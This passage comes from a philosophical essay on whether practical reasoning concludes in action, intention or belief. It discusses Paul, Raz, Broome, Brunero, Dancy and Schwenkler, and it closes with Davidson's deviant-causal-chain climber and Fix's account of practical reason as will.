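Paul thinks reasoning is over by this point. On her view, it ends in an intention to perform a type of action, which leaves many particulars open. If you have decided to sign a contract and there are fifteen pens on the table, you just take one. Paul calls this "plumping", and denies that it is reasoning because "it requires no further judgment of choiceworthiness." She attributes it to an executive capacity, which lets people start acting without a judgement about reasons. Brunero agrees. A driver who finds ten equally good parking spots, or a shopper who takes one of many equally good cans of tomatoes, has an intention that guides the selection but doesn't reason about which to take.

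This is convincing for pens and cans. It would be strange to say that you hadn't finished reasoning about the contract until you picked up a particular pen. A defender of the action view can reply, as Dancy would, that your reasons favoured signing the contract and that you signed it, whichever pen you used.

The dinner is a harder case for Paul, because the three meals differ and the cook can say what is good about the one she chose. Schwenkler gives two reasons for counting the cook's choice as reasoning. First, making chicken for dinner isn't like doing something "for no reason" or "just because I wanted to". If you ask her why she is chopping onions, she will say that she is making chicken, and if you ask why she is making chicken, she will say that it's for dinner. Second, she chooses the meal consciously and can put her grounds into words, which isn't true of the way her brain adjusts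 the path of the knife.

Paul could accept both points and still say that the cook's answers explain why she is making dinner, and what is good about chicken, but not why she chose chicken over tofu. This seems right, but it raises a problem for the intention view. Suppose the cook decides on chicken at noon, so that it has time to thaw. Her reasons support this decision no better than they will support cooking chicken that evening. If making chicken goes beyond what her reasoning settled, so does deciding to make it, and her reasoning led her only to intend to make one of the three meals.

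It would be strange for reasoning to end in a decision to make chicken, tofu or sausage, because someone who says she has decided that hasn't decided what to make. An intention to make chicken lets the cook stop considering the alternatives, which is what Bratman thinks intentions are for. If choices among acceptable options don't count as conclusions of practical reasoning, the intention view no longer covers many of the decisions that made it attractive.

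Raz thinks that in such cases neither the action nor the intention is part of the reasoning. He uses the earlier test, on which accepting an argument's premises but not its conclusion must be a mistake. As Brunero explains, you can believe that you have *sufficient* reason to do something and not intend to do it, without making a mistake. The cook believes she has sufficient reason to make sausage the whole time she is making chicken. On the belief view, her reasoning can end in the belief that she has sufficient reason to make each meal. These three beliefs are consistent, so the view can handle ties. But they don't answer her original question of what to make.

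### One bale or the other

Buridan's ass is a hungry donkey halfway between two identical bales of hay. It would starve if it had to wait for a stronger reason to choose one. Brunero reports that Broome thinks you could, in such a case, observe that you must eat hay to survive and reason correctly from that to a decision to eat from the left bale. You would have equally good reason to eat from the right one.

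Broome's theory of permissions explains this, because rationality can permit you to draw either of two conclusions without requiring one in particular. So there may be nothing wrong with accepting the premises and not drawing the conclusion, and Raz's test fails. The cook's decision at noon can therefore still count as the conclusion of reasoning. But the intention view also loses an argument against the action view. If reasoning can end in a decision that the premises don't single out, then it is no objection to the action view that the premises don't single out an action. Broome has to rely instead on his point about physical ability.

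Permissions create a further problem. Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in attitudes*, illustrate it with a version of another of Broome's examples. You intend to visit Venice, and you believe that you can get there only by boat or by train and that both are equally good. From these premises, you reason to an intention to take the boat. But you still have all three premises, so it seems that you could now use them again and form an intention to take the train as well. Dietrich and Staras consider four explanations of why you don't:

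- You reason only to the intention to take a boat or a train. Either an automatic process or a choice then narrows it down.
- Your reasoning also depends on your *not* already having either specific intention, and this stops being the case once you have chosen the boat.
- If you start reasoning again, you remember that you intend to take the boat, and you can't derive an intention to take the train with that in mind.
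- You need an extra premise, the belief that you don't yet intend either means. Once you have chosen the boat, this belief is false.

The first explanation resembles Paul's view, and the authors aren't sure that it avoids reasoning. If you simply choose the boat, you presumably do so because you intend to take one of the two options and think they are equally good. But those attitudes could also be the premises of an inference, and the authors leave open how simply choosing would differ from inferring. They find the second explanation hard to reconcile with conscious reasoning, since you can't bring the absence of an intention to mind the way you can an intention.

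The fourth seems closest to ordinary experience, because people who are wondering what to do usually know they haven't decided. But it makes practical reasoning rather unusual, because drawing the conclusion makes one of the premises false. The detective's evidence, by contrast, stays true after she identifies the culprit.

In *The Beliefs and Intentions of Buridan's Ass*, Dellsén and Sharadin (2017) deny that there is any deep contrast between the detective and the cook. They argue that we should compare beliefs with intentions, not with actions. They think both come in degrees, and that a stronger belief or intention needs a stronger reason. If the donkey has no evidence about which bale is bigger, it shouldn't be more confident that one is bigger than that the other is. If it has no better reason to go left than right, it shouldn't intend either more strongly. It should strongly intend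 to go to *one* of the bales, and it may then go to either. So on their view we may choose arbitrarily which action to take, but not which to intend more strongly.

If this is right, it counts against the intention view. At noon the cook would have to intend equally strongly to make chicken and to make tofu, which wouldn't help in deciding what to thaw. Dellsén and Sharadin do leave some room for the intention view, because their principle doesn't cover someone who intends to make chicken and has no intention of any strength about tofu. But this seems to bring back the original contrast. Having chosen chicken, the cook can sensibly stop thinking about tofu, whereas a detective can't settle on the butler by ceasing to have any opinion about the gardener.

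### Are ties a defect?

Dancy thinks that reasoning is responding to a situation in the way it most favours, but he accepts that ties happen. He says that someone who finds two courses of action equally good has "a perfect right to select either". But he regards such a tie as a bad case, and doesn't want it to "infect" our account of the good case, in which the reasoner finds one way of acting that the situation most favours. This fits his method of explaining unusual cases by their resemblance to central ones. He can then say that the cook concludes by making chicken, but only by treating much ordinary reasoning as less than ideal.

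Schwenkler replies that nothing is bad about the cook's situation. People are often in it, and they aren't irrational to pick one of the options. He suspects it looks defective only to someone who already thinks practical reasoning must work like reasoning to belief. Even if ties were bad cases, Dancy would still have to explain why the cook can choose while the detective has to suspend judgement.

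Dancy could weaken his claim and say that reasoning ends in *one of* the ways of acting that the situation most favours. Schwenkler objects to this too, because it assumes that we can rank all the options on a single scale. Health, taste, cost and ease of preparation may not add up to an overall score. Chicken and tofu might both be acceptable because each has a good enough reason in its favour and no decisive defect, rather than because they are exactly equal.

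Schwenkler concedes that he has no decisive argument against an overall ranking, and that it would neatly explain why choices are difficult and how people make bad ones. But he thinks we can explain these things without it. Choices are difficult partly because it takes work to identify the options and what is good about each, and partly because choosing one doesn't make the others less good. If a parent makes a meal to which one of the children is allergic, the choice is bad in itself, not because other meals would have been better. His larger worry is that calling an action "most favoured" makes it seem true by definition that practical rationality is about maximising value, when this is a controversial claim that needs a defence.

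The allergy example is persuasive, but comparisons are harder to avoid when the defect is small. Suppose a shop has two chickens that differ only in price, and the cook knowingly buys the one that costs slightly more. Schwenkler says an option is good enough if it isn't bad and is no worse than the alternatives in the respects that count in its favor. The more expensive chicken seems to meet this standard, since it is just as healthy and tasty as the other, but buying it is a little silly. He could add that an option isn't good enough if another is better in one respect and worse in none. That would require some comparisons, but not measuring everything on a single scale.

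### A question with no answer yet

Schwenkler himself explains the contrast by saying that the detective's question had an answer before she started to reason. The butler either did it or didn't, and she is reasoning to find out which. Nothing has settled the cook's question, "What shall I do?", in advance. Her reasons limit what she can sensibly choose, but within those limits the answer is whatever she decides. By contrast, a runner whose fitness will let him run a mile in a bit under six minutes can't decide to run it in five. He can only predict his time from the evidence.

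Sebastian Rödl, whom Small quotes, similarly says of practical reasoning that "its office is to arrive at a specification." If so, the cook's reasoning was supposed to take her from the general aim of making dinner to one way of doing it, and the fact that her premises left several meals open is no objection.

This seems to be the most plausible account of the dinner, and it allows the action view to count making chicken as a conclusion. But it gives up part of what made Dancy's version appealing, the idea that premises could support an action much as they support a belief. It also doesn't favour the action view over the intention view. Schwenkler says that we answer the question of what to do by acting, but the cook who settled on chicken at noon had also answered it, hours before she turned on the stove.

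The cook can intend to make chicken or tofu without intending either in particular, but she can't make chicken or tofu without making one in particular. Someone who thinks that reasoning extends to action therefore has to count picking a meal as part of the reasoning. A defender of the intention view can instead agree with Paul that an open intention was enough, but this implies that the cook had finished working out what to make before she picked a meal.

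## Knowing what one ought to do and not doing it: whether reasoning ends in belief

Suppose a woman is still reading a novel after her lunch break has ended. She thinks carefully about what to do. Her colleagues are waiting for a report she promised them by five, and the novel will be just as good this evening. She concludes, correctly, that she ought to go back to work. But she keeps reading, without having decided either to stay or to go back in ten minutes.

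Much of the support for the belief view comes from cases of weak will like hers. Raz imagines questioning such a person. We might ask why she is still reading, but it would be odd to ask, "When will you finish your reasoning?" According to Brunero, Raz thinks the reasoning is clearly over and that "Only the problem of resolve remains." She has reached a belief and formed no intention, so her reasoning must have ended in the belief.

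In *Reason, Reasons & Normativity*, a 2007 draft, Raz uses the case of the woman with the novel to argue against Broome. Broome argued that reasoning doesn't end in action because acting takes physical ability, but this doesn't exclude mental acts, or omissions such as not answering the phone. Raz suggests the more general explanation that people can fail to act without any failure of reasoning, which covers mental acts and omissions as well as the paralysed arm. But if this shows that reasoning doesn't end in action, it also shows that reasoning doesn't end in intention, because weakness of will kept the woman from forming an intention even though her reasoning was faultless.

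A defender of the intention view could say that Raz has assumed what he needs to prove, since on that view anyone who fails to form the intention has failed to finish reasoning. Raz answers that he is only reminding us of something we know. If someone asked the woman why she hadn't finished reasoning, she could truthfully reply that she had. This is persuasive about her, but it may not be true of everyone who reasons about what to do.

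Audi (2006) also holds the belief view, but he gives the reasoner's end a more prominent place. In *Practical reasoning and ethical decision*, he describes reasoning with one premise that expresses an end, another about a means to it, and a conclusion that is a judgement about what to do. For example, you want to read, and turning on the light would let you read, so you should turn on the light. If you then turn it on, you act on your reasoning, but the act isn't part of it. Audi therefore objects that the action view makes practical reasoning a hybrid of reasoning and something else.

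Alvarez accepts the description but does not see it as an objection. She thinks practical reasoning is distinctive because it is a hybrid, in which someone acts for a purpose on the basis of theoretical reasoning. She therefore concedes most of Audi's position. They agree on what the parts are but disagree about whether "practical reasoning" refers to the whole or to the first part.

### Does the argument prove too much?

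Dancy has two answers to Raz. One is to accept that the weak-willed woman hasn't completed her reasoning, but add that rationality doesn't require people to finish all the reasoning they start. Brunero thinks this misses the point, because Raz claimed that she had completed her reasoning, not that it would be unfair to blame her for stopping halfway.

The other answer is that the argument would also rule out beliefs as conclusions. A father might recognise overwhelming evidence that his son committed a terrible crime, and think he ought to believe it, but be unable to bring himself to. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, the equivalent for belief of weakness of will. The father doesn't seem to have any more reasoning to do, so by Raz's standard, theoretical reasoning can't end in a belief either. Nor can the woman's reasoning end in the belief that she ought to go back to work, since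 she could think she ought to believe this and still not believe it.

In the published version of his paper, Raz makes a claim that would answer this. He holds that to recognise a sufficient case for a belief *is* to adopt the belief, so there is no further step that could fail. He makes an exception for pathological cases, in which a person meets some of the criteria for being in a mental state but not others. The father, who says that the evidence is overwhelming but doesn't treat it that way, could be such a case. The woman with the novel isn't pathological in this sense, because people quite often see that they have conclusive reason to do something and don't form the intention to do it.

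But the contrast is less sharp than Raz needs. He also says that people who don't respond *at all* to a reason for action don't fully recognise it. Presumably the woman feels a little guilty, or thinks well of a colleague who has gone back on time. The father may lie awake at night, or avoid reading about the trial. If partial responses are enough for her to count as recognising her reason, it is hard to see why they aren't enough for him.

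Brunero notices that both cases have the same unusual structure, in which the person begins with a belief about what they ought to do or believe, and the missing step is to form an attitude that matches it. He doubts that this step is reasoning and is willing to concede the point to Raz, rather than try to show that either person has left some reasoning undone. But people can reason to intentions without starting from any such belief.

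### Driving up 27th Street

Brunero describes a man who thinks he ought to stay at home tonight but intends to go to a party. He believes that he must drive up 27th Street to get there, and from that intention and belief he forms an intention to drive up 27th Street. Suppose that something distracts him just before he forms this second intention. We would readily say that he didn't finish his reasoning, because he had discovered a fact about the route but hadn't yet put it together with his plan.

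The man thinks he ought not to drive up 27th Street, because he ought not to go out. So he doesn't accept the hidden premise one might add to fit his reasoning into Raz's pattern, "I ought to intend to drive up 27th Street." If he did accept it, his reasoning would end there, and the intention would come afterwards. R. Jay Wallace, borrowing a term from Aristotle, calls this kind of skill in pursuing an end one disapproves of "cleverness".

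The hidden premise would also make ordinary reasoning too sophisticated, because people would need the concept of what one ought to intend just to work out how to get to a party. Reasoning to a belief doesn't require a premise about what one ought to believe either. The father believes that his son didn't commit the crime, and that if his son didn't, someone else did. He can infer that someone else did it while still believing that he ought to think his son is guilty.

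Raz has a reason for resisting such examples. He considers someone who intends to read philosophy this evening and knows that reading Kant's *Groundwork* would be a way of doing so. It seems she could reason to an intention to read the *Groundwork*. But the same relation holds between an intention to murder someone and an intention to murder one's neighbour's child, and there the first intention does nothing to warrant the second. Raz says it would be more appropriate for the person with these murderous intentions to look for a way to get rid of them.

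He concludes that reasoning can warrant an intention only if it includes the interim conclusion that one has an undefeated reason for that intention, meaning a reason that no opposing reason outweighs. The party-goer never reaches that interim conclusion, so on this account his reasoning doesn't warrant his intention.

That seems right, but it doesn't show that he wasn't reasoning. Anscombe's poisoner can reason validly towards a bad end, just as someone can reason validly from false premises. Raz accepts something similar about beliefs, saying that successful reasoning warrants its conclusion only on the assumption that the unexamined propositions we relied on are warranted too. A defender of the intention view can say the same of the unexamined intentions we rely on. The murderer's reasoning warrants his second intention only if his first one was warranted, which it wasn't.

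### Nothing left to realise

Raz's other argument relies on the claim that we reason successfully when we come to *realise* something, in extreme cases with a feeling of "Eureka!". Brunero, setting out the argument from a 2015 paper by Raz, stresses that a realisation in this sense is an experience and not a belief. It also doesn't have to be a realisation that the conclusion is true. For example, a student who already believes a theorem may work through the proof and realise how the axioms support it.

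On one reading, the argument is that realising something leads to a belief, so reasoning must conclude in a belief. Brunero replies that the belief might be only that the premises *support* the conclusion, and that the premises and conclusion could themselves be attitudes of another kind, such as suppositions. Someone who supposes that the Yankees win their division can go on to suppose that the Red Sox, who play in the same division, don't. They can see that the first supposition supports the second without believing either.

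The other reading makes the argument stronger. It has two steps:

1. Anyone who reasons to an intention must first reach the belief that she has conclusive reason to do the thing in question.
2. Once she has that belief, she has nothing left to discover. If she goes on to form the intention, she is applying what she already knows.

Raz supports the first step with an example. His employer gives him a £1,000 bonus, and he wonders whether he must give it to charity. He concludes that he could reasonably give it to charity, give it to his children or buy a computer. He might now intend to do one of the three, but he isn't irrational if he doesn't, because he may want to see whether other good options turn up. So believing that one has *sufficient* reason to do something doesn't commit one to an intention, and Raz infers that only believing that one has conclusive reason could.

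Raz also uses the bonus example to object to how the intention view classifies reasoning. On that view, his thinking was practical if one option came out clearly best and he formed an intention accordingly, but theoretical if it ended in a three-way tie. Nobody could have told which it was until the last moment. Raz finds this implausible, since the two trains of thought might be identical up to that point.

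Broome would reject the first step, because he thinks that rationality can permit an intention without requiring it. Raz considers a different way of rejecting it, which a remark by the philosopher Peter Railton suggested to him. Perhaps people have two routes from the same facts, one to the belief that they must do something and the other directly to the intention to do it. Raz replies that the second route isn't really direct. The facts justify the intention only if no opposing reasons defeat them, so a person's reasoning justifies her in forming the intention only if she has concluded that none do.

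This reply seems to ask too much, because the strength of someone's reasons can make her reasoning good without being something she reasons about. Evidence justifies a belief only if it is strong enough, but people don't normally reason, "My evidence is strong enough, so I may believe this." In *Ethics and Practical Reasoning*, Silverstein says he can weigh evidence and arrive at a belief without thinking of the evidence as reasons or of the belief as one he ought to have. He thinks he can weigh considerations about lunch and reach a decision in the same way.

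### Achilles and the Tortoise

The party-goer is a counterexample to the first step, because he forms an intention without believing that he has conclusive reason to do what he intends. Brunero suggests that he still realises something, namely how he is going to get to the party, which he didn't know as long as he had no intention of taking the only road there. Raz could object that this realisation comes too late, since the man has it *by* forming the intention, and a realisation ought to be the basis for a conclusion. Brunero then suggests that the man may realise something earlier, either that he must take 27th Street or that his intention and his belief together support intending to take it.

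Raz can then reply, as before, that once the man has realised this, he has nothing left to discover, so whatever he does next isn't reasoning.

Brunero answers that if every step of reasoning had to involve a new realisation, some of the simplest reasoning would be ruled out. Someone might believe that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, and realise that these beliefs support *q*, but not yet believe *q*. Coming to believe *q* wouldn't count as a step of reasoning, because it would involve no new realisation.

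Lewis Carroll wrote a dialogue about a character in this position. The Tortoise accepts *p*, and accepts that if *p* then *q*, but won't accept *q*. Achilles offers him a further premise, that if both of those are true then *q* is true. The Tortoise accepts this too and still won't accept *q*. Achilles could go on adding premises for ever. The Tortoise already has the premises he needs and has nothing more to discover, but he still has to draw the conclusion.

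Brunero borrows Gilbert Harman's distinction between two phases of reasoning. In the first, people reflect on their beliefs and plans and consider possibilities. In the second, they change their minds. Discoveries belong to the first phase, but Harman counts both phases as reasoning. If Harman is right, Raz's mistake is to expect discoveries in the second phase too.

Raz could deny that belief involves the second phase. In a later reply to Dancy, he says that we acquire the concluding belief "of necessity" when we become convinced of what the inference establishes. On this account, the Tortoise isn't convinced, whatever he says, and anyone who was convinced would have no further step to take. Intention is different, because a person can be fully convinced without forming an intention.

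But seeing that two beliefs support a third doesn't settle what to believe. If *q* is absurd, the sensible response may be to give up *p* or the claim that *p* leads to *q*. Brunero points out that the party-goer is in the same position. On learning that he would have to take 27th Street, he might decide that the party isn't worth the drive. In both cases the person sees what supports what but still has to revise his attitudes one way or the other. It would be strange to say that his reasoning was over before he had done so.

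### From "I ought" to intending

Brunero's replies do not resolve Raz's example of the woman with the novel. She has no further end to reason from, only her belief that she ought to go back to work. The question is whether she could reason from that belief to an intention.

Broome thinks that a person can reason her way from believing she ought to do something to intending to do it, and much of his work on reasoning grew out of the question of whether she can. Near the start of *Rationality Through Reasoning*, he divides people into "sheep", who are strongly disposed to intend what they believe they ought to do, and "goats", who aren't. He finds this division unsatisfying on its own, because we expect it to be at least partly up to people which they are. He therefore looks for something a person can *do* to bring herself to intend what she believes she ought to do, and not just a causal process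 that turns the sheep's beliefs into intentions.

Such reasoning would have a requirement of rationality behind it. Broome (2013), in *Enkrasia*, puts it roughly as the requirement to intend to do what you believe you ought to do. (He calls the requirement "Enkrasia", in contrast to *akrasia*, the Greek word for weakness of will.) The precise version is longer. Rationality requires you to intend something now if you believe all of the following:

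- You yourself ought to do it.
- If you now intended to do it, then because of that you would do it.
- If you did not now intend to do it, then because of that you would not do it.

The last two conditions require that the matter be up to you. Someone may believe that she ought to get to sleep but know that trying will keep her awake, so she doesn't meet the second condition. Someone who believes that she ought to keep breathing during a film doesn't meet the third, because she will breathe anyway. Neither is irrational for lacking the intention.

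The third condition also answers one of Raz's objections. He imagines someone who works out what she should do in ten years but doesn't form an intention now. He sees nothing irrational in this, since knowing what to do is as good a guarantee as she could have that she will do it. Broome can agree that she isn't irrational, because she doesn't believe that her action in ten years depends on what she intends today, and so the requirement doesn't yet apply to her. It does apply to the woman with the novel, if she believes that she won't go back to work unless she now intends to.

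Reisner argues that the requirement, in its classic form, may not be a requirement of rationality at all. *The Enkratic Requirement* (2013) makes the opposite criticism, that it demands too little. Suppose the woman believes she ought to go back because of her promise, but intends to go back only because the café is getting noisy. Her belief and intention match only by accident. On this stricter view, she must base both on the same considerations. That would fit Railton's idea of two parallel routes quite well, because the promise would support her intention directly, as well as supporting her belief.

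Even if the requirement holds, people may not satisfy it by reasoning, and Raz doubts that they do. "P" entails "P", he says, but nobody can reason from P to P, and going from "I must do this" to intending to do it seems to involve just as little thought. The comparison isn't exact, since the intention is a different attitude from the belief. But he is right that the woman wouldn't have to work anything out to form the intention.

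Fink doubts instead whether such reasoning is correct. He imagines Ralph, who is attracted to evil for its own sake. Ralph intends to be evil and believes that to be evil he must not do what he ought to do, so he intends not to do what he ought. He also believes that he ought to help his neighbours. By ordinary means-end reasoning, he comes to intend *not* to help them. But if correct reasoning also required him to intend what he believes he ought to do, it would require him to intend to help them. Fink says that the two kinds of reasoning can't both be correct, and that means-end reasoning has the stronger claim to be.

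A supporter of Broome's requirement should probably reject Fink's assumption that Ralph's attitudes are compatible before he begins to reason. If the requirement is genuine, someone who intends not to do what he believes he ought to do is already irrational, and it is no surprise that he can reason his way to conflicting intentions. People with contradictory beliefs can likewise derive contradictory conclusions by valid steps. So Ralph's case doesn't refute the requirement, though it does show that someone who rejects the requirement can't be argued into it by means-end reasoning.

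### Tomatoes, garlic and ginger

Many philosophers have the more basic complaint that a belief isn't practical enough to be the conclusion. Alvarez says that a judgement such as "I ought to do this" is "not practical", because a person may reach it without deciding anything, let alone acting. Fink also thinks the belief can't be the conclusion, because it needs a further step before it leads to action. Brunero notes that Patricio Fernandez supports the action view with a similar consideration.

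Fink's version is hard to reconcile with his remarks about Ralph. He says that a belief about what one ought to do needs more *reasoning* to become truly practical, but he doubts that correct reasoning requires anyone to move from the belief to the intention. If that step isn't reasoning, he hasn't ruled out that the reasoning ends in the belief.

Brunero replies by asking what intentions do that beliefs can't. Suppose you are planning dinner and reason to an intention to buy a can of tomatoes. The intention leads you to work out which aisle to look in, and then to take one of several equally good cans off the shelf. But the belief that you ought to buy a can of tomatoes could guide you through the same steps. Fink thinks an intention can cause an action without further reasoning, but Brunero says most intentions can't. Someone who intends to buy a house or become an art historian still has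 a lot to think about.

A critic might say that the belief guides you only through a matching intention. First you believe that you ought to buy tomatoes, then you intend to buy them, and only then can you rationally decide to take the can on the left. If you skipped the intention, you would believe that you ought to buy tomatoes without intending to, which Broome's requirement forbids.

Suppose you believe that you ought to buy either garlic or ginger. You can go straight from this belief to a decision to buy ginger. You never have an intention with the content "garlic or ginger", but you know that you don't need one, because intending to buy ginger is enough. So the requirement's third condition isn't met, and you aren't being irrational. Similarly, someone who believes that she ought to do something fun this evening may simply decide to get out the board games.

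This shows that a belief can lead rationally to a specific decision without a general intention in between, but not that it can lead to action without any intention, since you had to intend to buy ginger before you bought any. Brunero can point out that a general intention to buy a can of tomatoes also leads to action by way of a more specific one. But he plays down a difference between the intention and the belief. If you intend to buy tomatoes, you have settled that you will buy some and can plan the rest of the meal accordingly, whereas if you only believe that you ought to, you may not have settled anything, as the woman with the novel shows. Alvarez was complaining about this possibility, and the example of the garlic and the ginger doesn't rule it out.

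Raz goes further than Brunero and thinks that a belief can shape what someone does without any intention. He describes a man who believes that he ought not to be disloyal, but who has never formed an intention about it because disloyalty has never crossed his mind. Brunero suspects that the man lacks only a *resolution*, an intention meant to withstand temptation. He may still have a general policy of loyalty, which is itself an intention.

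Brunero concludes that practical reasoning can end either in an intention or in a belief about what one has conclusive or sufficient reason to do. He calls this the Disjunctive View. On this view, the woman's reasoning ended in a belief and the party-goer's ended in an intention, which fits what people naturally say about both of them. The view also resolves Raz's complaint about the bonus, because thinking about how to use £1,000 can count as practical whether it ends in a decision or in a tie between the options.

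Brunero's view has a slightly odd consequence. He doubts that one can reason from "I ought" to an intention, so if the woman does eventually form an intention to go back to work, it probably isn't the conclusion of her reasoning, even though it fits her better judgement. The party-goer's intention, by contrast, is the conclusion of his reasoning, although he thinks he shouldn't have it.

### How much of this is about words?

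Brunero remarks that the argument over whether beliefs are practical enough is in danger of becoming merely verbal. He compares reasoning about how he should have commuted yesterday with reasoning about how to commute tomorrow. He might weigh the same routes in the same way, but only the second could end in an intention. Raz makes the point with two people. You and I each think about *my* problem overnight, and the next day we find that we agreed at every stage. On the intention view, I was reasoning practically and you weren't. Raz thinks that this way of classifying reasoning "responds to no theoretical concerns". (He admits that an opponent has a reply, because only I can use my intention as a premise. You can use only the fact that I have it.)

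The disagreement about the woman with the novel also looks largely verbal. Raz doesn't think she is rational. He counts a capacity as part of what he calls Reason if its misuse can be irrational in its own right, and not just because of some other irrationality. The ability to form intentions passes this test, so he counts it among our rational powers, although he doesn't count its use as reasoning. Raz and Broome can therefore agree that the woman's belief is correct, that she is irrational for not forming the intention, and that no further evidence would help her. They would still disagree about whether to call the missing step "reasoning", but learning more about her wouldn't settle that.

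Silverstein describes a case in which the choice of words hides a real distinction. He knows that he ought to have lunch at home tomorrow. He overeats in restaurants, money is tight, and he has everything he needs for one of his favourite sandwiches. But he hasn't decided where to have lunch. He hasn't even thought about it, and he sees no point in deciding tonight. He concludes that "What ought I to do?" and "What shall I do?" are two questions, and that he has answered the first without taking up the second. (Davidson would say that he has not yet made the unconditional judgement, which Silverstein finds obviously wrong as a description of his evening.)

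Someone who accepts this can hold the belief view about the first question and the intention view about the second. The two views then conflict only if Raz is right that nobody answers the second question by reasoning. That is a substantive claim, and the party-goer is good evidence against it. Raz suspects that intentions aren't essential to reasoning about what to do, and that the reasoning would be much the same without them. But suppose the party-goer has a neighbour who also knows that the way to the party is up 27th Street, and who is staying at home. She can believe everything he believes, including that they both ought to stay in. She forms no intention to drive anywhere, and she hasn't overlooked anything. If he forms no such intention, while still meaning to go to the party and believing there is no other way to get there, he has failed to connect his intention to go with his belief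 about the route.

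## Davidson's climber: what connects reasons, intention and bodily movement

Once the party-goer intends to drive up 27th Street, he still has to get into the car and turn the key. Philosophers who agree about what he believes and intends still need to explain how those attitudes lead to the movements of his hands. It isn't enough to say that the attitudes cause the movements, because Davidson found a case in which a person's attitudes cause a movement that fits them without the person acting.

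In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. Davidson says it may still be true that "he never chose to loosen his hold, nor did he do it intentionally" (quoted in *On deviant causal chains*).

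A climber who dropped the man on purpose could have had the same desire and belief, and these would also have caused his hand to open. So the murderer and the unlucky climber must differ in some other way.

### Reasons as causes

In 1963, Davidson argued that the reasons for which people act cause what they do, a view known as the causal theory of action. Suppose a woman goes to a pub where her brother is drinking. She would like to see him, and she would also like a beer. Each desire gives her a reason to go, but she may have gone only for the beer. Davidson thought that in such a case the desire for a beer caused her to go and the desire to see her brother didn't.

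By 1978, Davidson had qualified the theory. As Keil explains in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, people act with a certain intention if attitudes that rationalise the action cause it "in the right way". Attitudes rationalise an action if they show what the person saw in doing it. The climber's attitudes caused his hand to open, but not in the right way, and philosophers call such a sequence a deviant causal chain.

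The causal theory is useful to anyone who thinks that reasoning ends in a belief or an intention, because causation can then connect that belief or intention to the action. But the theory doesn't require either view. In 1970, Davidson accepted the causal theory and still found cogent Aristotle's remark that the conclusion is an action.

Keil compares the climber with two earlier cases. Daniel Bennett imagined a gunman who shoots at someone and misses, but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Roderick Chisholm imagined a reckless driver who wants to kill his uncle and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. The gunman intentionally fired a gun and the driver intentionally drove a car, and things went wrong afterwards. John Bishop calls this nonbasic deviance. The climber is a case of basic deviance, because things went wrong between his attitudes and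 the movement of his hand, and he did nothing intentionally.

Keil points out that the problem remains even if the climber has made up his mind. Suppose he forms the intention to let go now, and having formed it unnerves him so much that his grip loosens before he can carry it out. A defender of the intention view therefore needs the words "in the right way" as much as someone who starts from beliefs and desires.

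### What is the right way?

Jerome Shaffer proposed that to bring about an end intentionally, a person must also bring about the means intentionally. This rules out the driver's case, since he didn't hit the pedestrian as a means of killing his uncle. More generally, we might require events to follow the person's plan. But Keil objects that events always depart a little from people's plans, and what people do is usually still intentional. Plans also leave out most of the details, as with the walk to the light switch. And the proposal doesn't help with the climber, because even if he had planned to open his fingers, his nervousness could have opened them before he carried out the plan.

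Alvin Goldman thought philosophers could leave the question to neurophysiologists, who would eventually discover how wants and beliefs normally lead to action. Keil replies that the distinction between normal and deviant causes does not exist in nature. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wanted them. A scientist could describe everything that happened in the climber's nervous system, but could not sort the processes into normal and deviant ones without already knowing which cases count as actions.

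D. M. Armstrong compared deviance to a malfunction in a computer. But the climber's deliberation worked well, and in the altered story it produced an intention. Alfred Mele looks for the fault at a later stage. He imagines agents who can act only when a new intention starts the signals to their muscles, and whose motor control shuts down if anything interferes with its normal guidance of their movements. An unnerved climber of this kind could not perform the action of dropping his companion. Mele leaves open whether human beings are built like this.

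A more promising idea is Harry Frankfurt's view that a movement is an action when the person guides it while it is happening. Suppose the rope catches on the climber's glove. If he were letting go on purpose, he would shake it free, and if he had second thoughts, he would tighten his grip. The unnerved climber's hand makes neither adjustment. Defenders of the causal theory can adopt this idea by requiring that the intention keep controlling the movement after starting it.

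This seems to describe the difference between the two men correctly, but it may not analyse that difference. A scientist could read the climber's intentions from his brain and work his muscles to match, adjusting them whenever he changed his mind. The movements would follow his intentions as closely as anyone could require, yet it is doubtful that *he* would be guiding them. We could add that the control must not pass through another person, but each such repair relies on our ability to recognise when someone is acting, which the causal theory was supposed to explain.

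Davidson despaired of specifying the right way. Keil calls this Davidson's defeatism and defends it. One of his reasons is that conditions strict enough to exclude every deviant case would be exceptionless laws connecting attitudes with actions, and Davidson thought there were none. *On deviant causal chains* also rejects the demand for a general criterion. People can tell the murderer from the unlucky climber without one. But if Davidson is right, the causal theory gives a necessary condition for acting for a reason, not a full account of it.

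### A capacity to carry out intentions

A defender of the intention view can also use Paul's idea of an executive capacity to connect reasons, intention and bodily movement. It seems right to say that the climber didn't use this capacity, because nervousness moved his hand, and that the person with the paralysed arm couldn't use it successfully.

One could ask what it is for a movement to come from such a capacity "in the right way". A defender of the intention view might reasonably reply that exercising a capacity is a basic notion that needs no further analysis. But then the intention view also relies on an unanalysed idea of doing something, so its defenders can't criticise rival views for relying on one.

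J. David Velleman made a related complaint that, in the causal theory, reasons cause an intention and the intention causes a movement, but no *person* does anything. Korsgaard tries to restore the person's role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that an action belongs to a person only if the person as a whole produces it, in accordance with principles that organise her as a constitution organises a state. What only a part of her produces may look like an action without being one. The climber's slip fits this description well. But Korsgaard's requirement is demanding, and people do many things intentionally while feeling divided about them.

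Jeremy Fix rejects the whole idea of adding a second capacity to practical reason. In *Intellectual Isolation*, Fix criticises Raz, Parfit, Wallace and others for treating practical reason as theoretical reason about a special subject, namely reasons to act. These philosophers need a separate will to explain how anyone acts on what she finds out, so that, as Gary Watson puts it, a person makes up her mind twice. Fix argues that this position undermines itself:

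1. If practical reason only finds out what reasons there are, its judgements by nature have nothing to do with action.
2. In that case, nobody can act *from* her judgement about her reasons.
3. But a reason for someone to act must be one that she could act from.
4. So there are no reasons to act, and nothing for this kind of practical reason to find out about.

Fix proposes instead that practical reason is the kind of will that human beings have. A tree is the way it is regardless of what anyone thinks about it, so thinking about it well means representing it as it already is. But when Fix decides to cook with his partner in order to spend time with him, he represents something that can exist only if it comes from that thought. If he sleepwalked through the same movements, he wouldn't be doing what he had decided to do.

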